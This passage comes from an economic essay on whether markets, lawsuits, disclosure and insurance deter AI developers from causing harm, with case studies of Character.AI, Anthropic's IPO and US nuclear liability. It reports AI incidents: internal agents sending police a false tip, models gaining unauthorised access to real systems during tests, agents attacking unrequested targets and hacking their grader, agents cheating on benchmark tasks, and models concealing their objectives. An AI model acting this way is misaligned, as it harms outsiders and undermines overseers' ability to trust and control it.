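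Together with Disney's licence, the bids come to about $52 million, less than 2% of what Google reportedly paid two years earlier. The court has not yet approved the sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general have objected because the app's sale includes the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company says it will not transfer minors' accounts or data. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

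The families' position depends on whether they had already settled. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several lawsuits without admitting liability. CNN counts five, including Garcia's. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money came from Google, which could easily pay, and how much came from Character.AI, which was nine months from bankruptcy.

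Families who had not settled are worse off. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the new owner can run the same app under the same name without taking on the old lawsuits. Injured users can then claim only against the money the bankrupt company receives. Normally, lenders with collateral and the bankruptcy's lawyers and advisers are paid first, and injured users share what is left with the other ordinary creditors.

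If $40 million of the cash is left after those payments, and ordinary creditors and injured users each have valid claims of $50 million, both groups would receive 40 cents on the dollar. These amounts are guesses, but the shortage is real, since two awards as large as the $28 million that a jury gave one 737 MAX victim's family would exceed the value of both winning bids. Character.AI was judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it might owe, long before it went bankrupt.

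### Who lost from each failure

GM, Cruise's majority owner, could have paid for the harm many times over, and it bore the loss itself. It had put in most of the money, still owned about 90% of Cruise when the regulator acted, and could not sell its stake before the bad news came out. The case is a clear warning to any executive at another robotaxi company who considers hiding part of an accident from a regulator.

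Character.AI's failure is a much weaker warning than Cruise's. Its founders sold before the lawsuits arrived, at a price that did not reflect any of the claims, so the loss from a ruined reputation fell mainly on creditors, victims and the staff who had stayed. A court can sometimes recover money that a company paid its owners before going bankrupt, but usually only if the company was already insolvent or the payment left it with too little to meet its debts. Either condition is difficult to show for the sale in August 2024, when nobody had yet sued and the app was still growing in popularity.

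Suing the people who left is more direct. Garcia's lawsuit named Google and both founders as well as the company, so its defendants included some with money. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names Shazeer and de Freitas personally, alongside the company, whose legal name is Character Technologies. The bankruptcy does not cancel claims against the founders. If such claims succeed, an early sale will protect founders less than it seemed to in 2024, and they will have more reason to look for harm before they sell.

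## Frontier AI developers in 2026: large valuations, late discoveries and warnings to investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could pay claims that would have ruined Character.AI many times over. It raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company that large has a strong financial reason to avoid ordinary accidents. Whether it has an equally strong reason to avoid catastrophes depends on how its value compares with the harm, and on how soon people would discover the harm and react.

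### What the leading developers have to lose

Anthropic first proposed an IPO price of $70 to $78 a share. The top of that range valued the company at $1.4 trillion according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026), but at $1.02 trillion according to *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026). The higher figure probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. By December 3 the price had reached about $120 (*Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, EconoTimes, 2026), which puts the company's value at roughly $1.6 trillion using the lower share count and $2.1 trillion using the higher.

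The harm from a $10 trillion disaster would still be about five or six times Anthropic's value. With the illustrative inputs used earlier (an 80% chance of attribution, a loss of half the firm's value and a three-year lag), its owners would expect to bear 5% to 6% of the harm. If they were certain to lose the firm's entire value immediately, they would bear 16% to 21%.

Nearly all of that value depends on Anthropic's profits growing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $7.4 billion of profit a year at that rate. If that profit never grew, it would be worth $74 billion at an interest rate of 10%, less than 5% of what investors are paying. The bank studies suggest that a franchise that depends on staying ahead of rivals gives a firm a reason to pay for tests, but not necessarily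 to postpone a release.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing. If that were spread evenly over ten years, which is only a guess at the schedule, it would be $75 billion a year, more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing one payment could put Anthropic in default on other debts. Anthropic could therefore fail after losing only some of its customers, so a scandal is more dangerous to it. The contracts also make it expensive to hold back a product that would bring in revenue.

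OpenAI is harder to assess because it has published less about its finances. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that law firms were working on an OpenAI share offering too. Until its shares trade, researchers can't use a daily share price to measure how investors react to its failures.

### The warnings in the prospectus

US law requires a company to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and to list in it the risks a reasonable investor would want to know about. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Mills reports that its list of risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for the list Meta published when it went public.

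Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that people inside the company share this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models produce a growing share of its code and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could undermine that work. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In the share-of-harm formula, this means that the detection lag may grow as Anthropic's models improve.

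Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a severe incident could bring lawsuits, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. Insurers have no reason to charge for losses they cannot pay, so a developer's premiums would not reflect the risk of the worst outcomes.

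These warnings are weak evidence of caution, because they are easy to write and protect the company. Investors can sue over a risk that a company knew about and left out, as Merck's shareholders did over Vioxx, but they have a weak case if the prospectus described it. The warnings are also written for people who might lose money on the shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down even the danger it did mention, treating extinction briefly and presenting alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

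Anthropic is more specific about competition, telling investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests show a need, but warns that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI models build better AI models, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

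Anthropic has already lost some business by restricting how its models are used. It refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The same decision can thus improve a developer's reputation with one group and ruin it with another, and the group that buys more will have more influence on the developer's later decisions.

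### Incidents that surfaced months later

In October 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that, months earlier, AI agents working inside the company had filled in visa forms and sent police a false tip. It learned of this from a later review of logs. Unlike the harm from Vioxx, the agents' conduct went unnoticed only because nobody had looked for it.

At 10% annual interest, a six-month delay reduces the present value of a penalty by only about 5%. The greater problem is that the agents may keep working with the same fault in the meantime, and that the developer holds the only record. The chance of attributing such conduct depends mainly on whether the developer searches its own logs and publishes what it finds.

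A developer that cared only about its profits might prefer not to search its logs for serious incidents. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the logs contain one, that disclosing it would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, and that a search costs $10 million. Searching and disclosing then has an expected cost of $210 million. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering an existing incident themselves, and the late discovery would cost the developer $3 billion. The expected cost of not searching is 0.20 × 0.05 × $3 billion, or $30 million. The search is worthwhile only if it also prevents at least $180 million in other expected losses. If an undiscovered fault could later cost the developer $50 billion, the chance of that loss, given an incident in the logs, would have to be at least 1.8%.

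The developer could also search for the fault, repair it and keep quiet, which is even better for the developer as long as nobody leaks it. Anthropic instead disclosed the incident. It may have done so out of honesty, because it expected a leak, or because it was about to sell shares and could have faced lawsuits for omitting a known problem. The public record does not show which reason mattered most.

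Other incidents came from tests. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case the model reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In July 2026, an Anthropic model being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, went beyond the test and acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute described the case that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm had resulted. It had run the test with some of the model's safeguards switched off.

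Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, a group of these agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in an episode involving the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them.

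In all of these cases the people affected were mostly outsiders rather than customers, such as a police force that receives a false tip or a programmer whose project an AI model attacks. The institute's case differs usefully from the others because an outside body ran the test and could publish the result whether or not the developer liked it. Anthropic's own safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

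### How customers, investors and staff reacted

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how any of these incidents affected a developer's sales, valuation or hiring. The surrounding events suggest that the effect on sales and valuation was small, but they are poor evidence because much else was happening at the same time.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (ABC News, *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO*, 2026), above the range it had proposed eight days earlier and only weeks after it had disclosed the incidents. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading, even though US share indexes hit a seven-month low (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic had earlier hoped for a higher valuation, and Sorace mentions talk of $1.5 trillion. Sorace attributes the lower target to Wall Street's doubts about the cost of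 AI, while Nolan points to a general fall in AI shares, and neither blames the agents' conduct.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which was slow by its own standards, and Mowshowitz says it struggled relative to OpenAI. Mowshowitz gives four explanations: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, a rival OpenAI model impressed them, one Anthropic model had problems with how it retained data, and demand may be lower in summer. The first three concern what customers themselves receive, and none concerns harm to outsiders. This fits the UK study of financial firms, in which investors punished firms for harming customers but not for harming third parties.

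When the revenue figure came out, traders in prediction markets quickly lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4%, even though they already expected a weak quarter. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is about $60 billion. Managers who see one slow quarter cost that much so soon, and see no cost from an incident involving strangers, will learn to worry more about quarterly results than about such incidents.

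The lawsuits against OpenAI allege harms closer to those that customers would care about. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Tech Policy Press described the suits that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* and counted more than a dozen private ones. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for younger users.

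No published figures show that OpenAI has lost customers because of the suits. OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in the quarter after Florida sued, which suggests that one state's lawsuit did not drive away many business customers. A company that uses OpenAI's models to write software has little reason to fear the harms that Florida described. The eight later suits are too recent to judge. If the states win, the suits could affect OpenAI mainly through damages and court orders, just as BP and PG&E were affected by legal action rather than by losing customers.

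Staff have reacted more visibly. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Few researchers understand the models, so losing one may hurt a developer more than losing a customer. But the departures may also leave Anthropic with staff who worry less about safety, and nobody has measured whether these departures made hiring harder.

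### Are the risks in share prices?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors demand a higher return on shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. Shen began with 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that mentioned both AI and risk. A statistical program grouped these articles into topics by the words they shared. Shen matched 14 of these topics to a published catalogue that divides AI risks into seven domains. Four domains had enough matching news to produce a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and social and environmental harm.

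For each company, Shen estimated how much the share price tended to move when one of these measures changed unexpectedly. This sensitivity is like β in an event study, except that it measures the response to news rather than to the market. If investors dislike exposure to a kind of news, they will hold shares that are sensitive to it only if those shares earn higher returns on average.

Only the misinformation measure passed this test reliably. The shares most sensitive to it returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive ones, or about 6% to 7% a year, after adjusting for the usual explanations of share returns. But the measure peaked mostly because of news about AI laws and government policy, so investors seem to have wanted compensation for uncertain regulation. The result is little evidence of how they view false information from chatbots.

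Shen could not test the domain closest to catastrophe, failures of AI systems themselves, because it produced no usable measure. Even a null result would not have shown that such failures leave share prices unaffected. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies doesn't need a higher return to accept a danger that threatens only one of them, because the others can make up for the loss. That danger can still lower the company's share price by lowering its expected profits. So the study leaves open the question that matters for deterrence, which is whether a developer's shares would fall if its model did serious harm.

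Even in theory, the risk of the largest disasters might not lower a developer's share price relative to the prices of other assets. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who accepts the lower figure believes there is a 10% chance that such a disaster will make Anthropic's shares worthless, along with government bonds, houses and the shares of every other company. Selling Anthropic's shares to buy any of these would offer no protection, so this risk gives the investor no financial reason to pay less for the shares of a developer that might cause the disaster than for other assets.

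### Which harms companies tell investors about

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with what the companies involved had told their investors. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models labelled both using a list of 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human reader on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the company had published suitable filings before and after.

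In half of those incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. In 44.5% of cases it disclosed the risk both before and after, and in 5.2% only afterwards. Whether companies disclosed a risk depended heavily on who was harmed.

| Kind of incident | Share whose type of risk the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
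| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |
| System failures, errors and attacks on AI systems | 33% |
| Damage to public information, democracy or the balance of power | 98% |

Chance does not explain the gap. In the last row, 1% of incidents had an earlier warning, compared with 29% when Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year.

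The obvious explanation is that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. A person whose private data leaks can complain, sue or leave, but no particular person can sue because the news has become less reliable. The study didn't measure costs, though, so some harms may have been expensive without appearing in the filings. Companies seem to be disclosing a wider range of harms. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although a general sentence about inaccurate AI output counted as a match.

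Companies seldom changed their warnings to investors after an incident. When a company had not warned of a risk beforehand, it added the warning after only 9% of incidents. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all incidents. Large size may be one reason. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single AI failure matters much to a company with so many other businesses. If so, investors may be least likely to notice harm caused by the large firms that can best afford to pay for it.

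Disclosure can still make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after their operators had to report safety records in financial filings. They also cite evidence that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the danger, in which case part of the penalty would have come earlier, through a lower share price. But a company could also publish many vague warnings to soften the market's response to later incidents.

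OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the comparison because neither had listed shares in the period it covers. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### Anthropic delays a training run

The best recent sign that a leading developer will give up something valuable for safety came on November 30, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would use the time to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

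*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real cost. If the delay only pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, it would lower their present value by 6 ÷ 52 × 10%, or about 1.2%, at a discount rate of 10% a year. At the share price before the announcement, that is $14 billion to $19 billion. Losing customers to a rival during the delay would add to the loss.

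Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day.

| Date | Anthropic share price |
|---|---|
| November 18, offering price | $83.00 |
| November 19, first close | about $97 |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 |
| November 30, close after the announcement | $106.45 |
| December 3 | about $120 |

The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors rewarded the delay. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that the price had also risen by more than 10% in the previous session, before the announcement. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough against encryption, and investors may have taken this as a sign of powerful new models. An event study could not separate the causes, since the shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate how they normally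 move with the market. A loss of 1.2% would in any case be impossible to detect on a day when the price moved more than ten times as much.

For the firm's better odds of survival to justify the delay, the delay would have to lower the chance of a ruinous failure by about 1.2 percentage points. The work done in those weeks might achieve that, but slowing down by itself probably would not, because smaller-scale research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a forecast that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and argues for a much longer halt.

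Reputation may have contributed to the decision. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and its standing with safety researchers was falling. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, its chief executive described wanting AI companies to compete on safety. But the decision has other possible explanations. Someone who believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity has a personal reason to slow down, unrelated to customers. A developer that wants a law to restrain the whole industry is more persuasive if it has already accepted some restraint. Protecting a model from theft also protects a commercial asset.

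Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company for as long as they stay. Ordinary shareholders could have sold their shares over the delay but probably couldn't have stopped it, so the delay is better evidence of the founders' beliefs than of market pressure. Founders who cared less about safety might not have paused, even with the same customers and investors.

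Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as a statement that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Anthropic's decision to delay training by six weeks on its own goes somewhat further than that, and rivals may feel some pressure to respond. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the same day, though supporting rules for everyone is a smaller sacrifice for a developer than postponing its own model.

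### Safety scores that buyers can compare

Public tests address the weakness in reputation more directly, because they let buyers see a fault before it causes harm. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
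| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In the earlier example, a firm needed a premium of 200 to stay careful when buyers had a 1% chance per period of discovering carelessness. If published tests raise that chance to 20%, a premium of 10 is enough. Customers also have reason to care about cheating, since they receive the bad work. The tracker is too new for anyone to have measured whether buyers use it.

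One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so a buyer could have inferred little about either from Google's general reputation. A firm's reputation is useful to buyers only if the firm applies similar care to all its products, and a cheap, fast model may get less care than the flagship.

Tests like these also measure common faults much better than rare ones. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without one. The result also depends on the model behaving in the test as it would outside, and Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at concealing their objectives is a reason to doubt that they do. Developers may also train their models to do well on the published scenarios, which would raise the scores more than it would improve safety.

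### Models that the developer cannot recall

A developer that lets the public download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up its usage logs, its power to suspend users and the option of withdrawing the model. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

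Attribution also becomes harder, because someone planning a crime can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run it on a private computer, leaving no record with the developer. If this lowers the chance of attribution from 80% to 10%, the share of harm the developer bears in the earlier example of a $1 trillion developer and a $10 trillion disaster falls from 3% to less than 0.4%. Even if investigators identify the model, the developer can blame whoever altered it, and customers may agree.

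Free copies also weaken the premium that is supposed to keep a firm honest. If other companies can run the same model and sell access to it, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computers. The developer then earns little from the model itself, so it has little to lose if people stop using it. A large company such as Amazon still has its other businesses to protect, but their customers mostly come for deliveries and data storage, and they would learn nothing about the quality of either from a crime committed with a modified copy of Ergo.

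Publishing weights can improve safety because outside researchers can examine them without the developer's permission and may find a fault that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. But finding a fault early helps much less than it would with a hosted model, because anyone who wants the fault can keep the old version even after the developer releases a corrected one.

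## Nuclear power: pooled liability and peer inspection

The owners of US nuclear power stations pay for one another's accidents and inspect one another's plants. Customers put little pressure on any single owner, because the electricity is the same however carefully a plant is run. A meltdown would also mostly harm people who live nearby, whether or not they buy the power. Several proposals for AI developers copy parts of this system.

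### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but utilities and equipment makers feared that one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and guaranteed victims some money. Congress has since extended the act to 2065, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

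Reactor owners must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. The premium for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. If an accident does more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A 5% surcharge can raise the full amount available, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more.

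After a severe release of radiation, the plant's owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that the owner was careless. The owner also takes on all the liability, so victims do not have to find out whether a pump maker or a builder was at fault. These rules raise the chance of attribution in the share-of-harm formula, but they help less when someone develops cancer years later and cannot show that radiation caused it.

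The shared layer makes owners pay for accidents at other companies' plants but hardly punishes the company at fault. Suppose a company with one reactor has an accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public. Insurance pays $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company at fault pays 1% of the harm, the same as every careful company with one reactor. It also loses its own plant, which may be a much stronger deterrent. Payment can also be slow. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor takes more than six years.

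### The cost of the cap

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against larger claims. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar US accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half the damage at Fukushima. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors generally choose good projects, but only if they face the full consequences of their choices. Supporters of the act reply that it secures money for victims, who might otherwise wait years for compensation or never get it.

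Estimates of the subsidy differ widely, partly because they depend on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, valued it at $60 million per reactor a year before 1982, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In a comment with the same title, Heyes and Liston‐Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and that their figures were four to ten times too high, which would bring the later figure down to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

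If the lowest estimate is right, the cap also barely weakens incentives, since no owner would spend more than $600,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $600,000. The same cap could be worth far more to an AI developer. A developer worth $1 trillion with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of up to $1 billion a year. Capping its damages at $16.3 billion would reduce the part of that loss due to lawsuits to about $16 million.

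### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its two reactors began to lose cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency water, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million of private cover then available. No US nuclear accident has cost the public more than private insurance could pay, so owners have never had to contribute to the shared layer of insurance.

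The plant's owner lost far more than $71 million. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, though insurers, customers and other utilities paid part of it, and the owner also lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. The prospect of such a loss should have been enough to make the owner careful, but as with the 737 MAX, the people in charge do not seem to have recognised the danger.

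Another company could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor, and the operators there had also cut the flow of emergency water. They noticed in time, and their reactor was running at low power, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country. According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, executives concluded that neither the public nor the government would distinguish between good and bad operators after another accident, so one at the worst plant in the country could close all the others.

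### How the operators inspect one another

By the end of 1979 the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of all the operators learn them at a yearly meeting. In Rees's account, much of INPO's influence came from the embarrassment of getting a bad grade in front of one's peers.

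Insurance gives INPO power even over an operator that does not care about embarrassment. The NRC requires every licensee to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance per site to pay for cleanup after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, sells this cover. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance and, with it, its licence. A plant's INPO grade also affects the premium it pays to NEIL, but the grades are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell by how much.

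Rees's best example of this power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had warned its managers for years about poor discipline. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO thought the company's recovery plan was inadequate and, unusually, shared its criticisms with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the president left. Customers could hardly have achieved this with a boycott, since they had no way of knowing what INPO knew.

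### Shared reputation and free riding

A shared reputation does not make each company careful without such inspections. Suppose that 50 companies would each lose $1 billion if any one of them had a serious accident. One company could lower its yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points for $10 million a year. This would save the industry an expected $50 million a year, but only $1 million of that would go to the company, so it would not do it. The other 49 would gain $49 million between them, so they have a reason to pay for inspectors, but each would prefer to let the others pay. NEIL's membership rule solves this free-rider problem because no operator can easily stay out.

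The economist Jean Tirole modelled such groups in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In the model, outsiders see only some of each member's past conduct, so they also judge the member by its group's record. The group's reputation matters only because this information is incomplete, but members gain by behaving well only if outsiders can see something of their individual conduct. INPO's grades made each plant's conduct more visible by showing insurers and fellow executives which plants were worst.

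Tirole also shows that a bad reputation can outlast the people who caused it. If outsiders distrust everyone in a group, a newcomer gains little from good conduct and may behave as badly as its predecessors. A disaster at one AI developer could similarly leave the others with less trust to protect, and so less reason to be careful.

AI developers share their reputation less completely than nuclear operators do, because business customers can tell one developer's model from another's. But lawmakers may respond to a disaster with rules for the whole industry. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, each developer may spend too little on safety partly because an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the industry's common reputation. Developers seem to take the possibility seriously. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, cites a report that executives at OpenAI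 and Anthropic have privately planned for the political backlash to a catastrophic AI incident.

### Whether the plants became safer

US plants became much more reliable after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Output rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to 88% in 2000, mainly because plants spent less time shut down.

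The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is limited evidence that US power reactors became safer. They had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before that accident and have run for about 4,600 since. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed the same, a single accident of that severity would still have had about a 10% chance of happening so early. The fall in minor incidents is stronger evidence because there were enough of them to show a trend, but it bears only indirectly on the risk of rare disasters.

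It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US operator joined, so researchers have no similar plants without INPO inspections for comparison. The NRC tightened its own rules at the same time, requiring better training and control rooms. Owners also had a growing financial reason to avoid shutdowns. About half of US reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse after the sales and that some measures improved, although some people had feared the new owners would neglect it. A reactor earns money only while it runs, so the work that prevents minor faults often also increases profit.

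INPO and the NRC both missed serious damage at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back water at very high pressure. Trout notes that commentators consider INPO very effective. Cases such as Peach Bottom make it likely that INPO prevented some accidents, but there is no good estimate of how many.

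INPO also had advantages that an AI equivalent would lack. Most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Trout attributes INPO's success partly to the constant threat of government action, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice. No U.S. agency has comparable power over AI models.

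### Insurers' withdrawal from AI risks

Most insurers have so far avoided covering AI risks. More than 60 insurance groups applied in 2026 to exclude AI losses from business policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. One insurer proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Specialist policies exist, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

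AI developers can buy only limited insurance. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a single copyright settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and is paying it from its own funds. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe incident.

Correlated failure is one reason for the low limits. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that pay $10 million each, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $180 million is enough to cover them in about 99 years out of 100. If all the customers use the same AI model and one fault causes every claim, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. To cover that year, it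 would have to hold more than 50 times as much in reserve.

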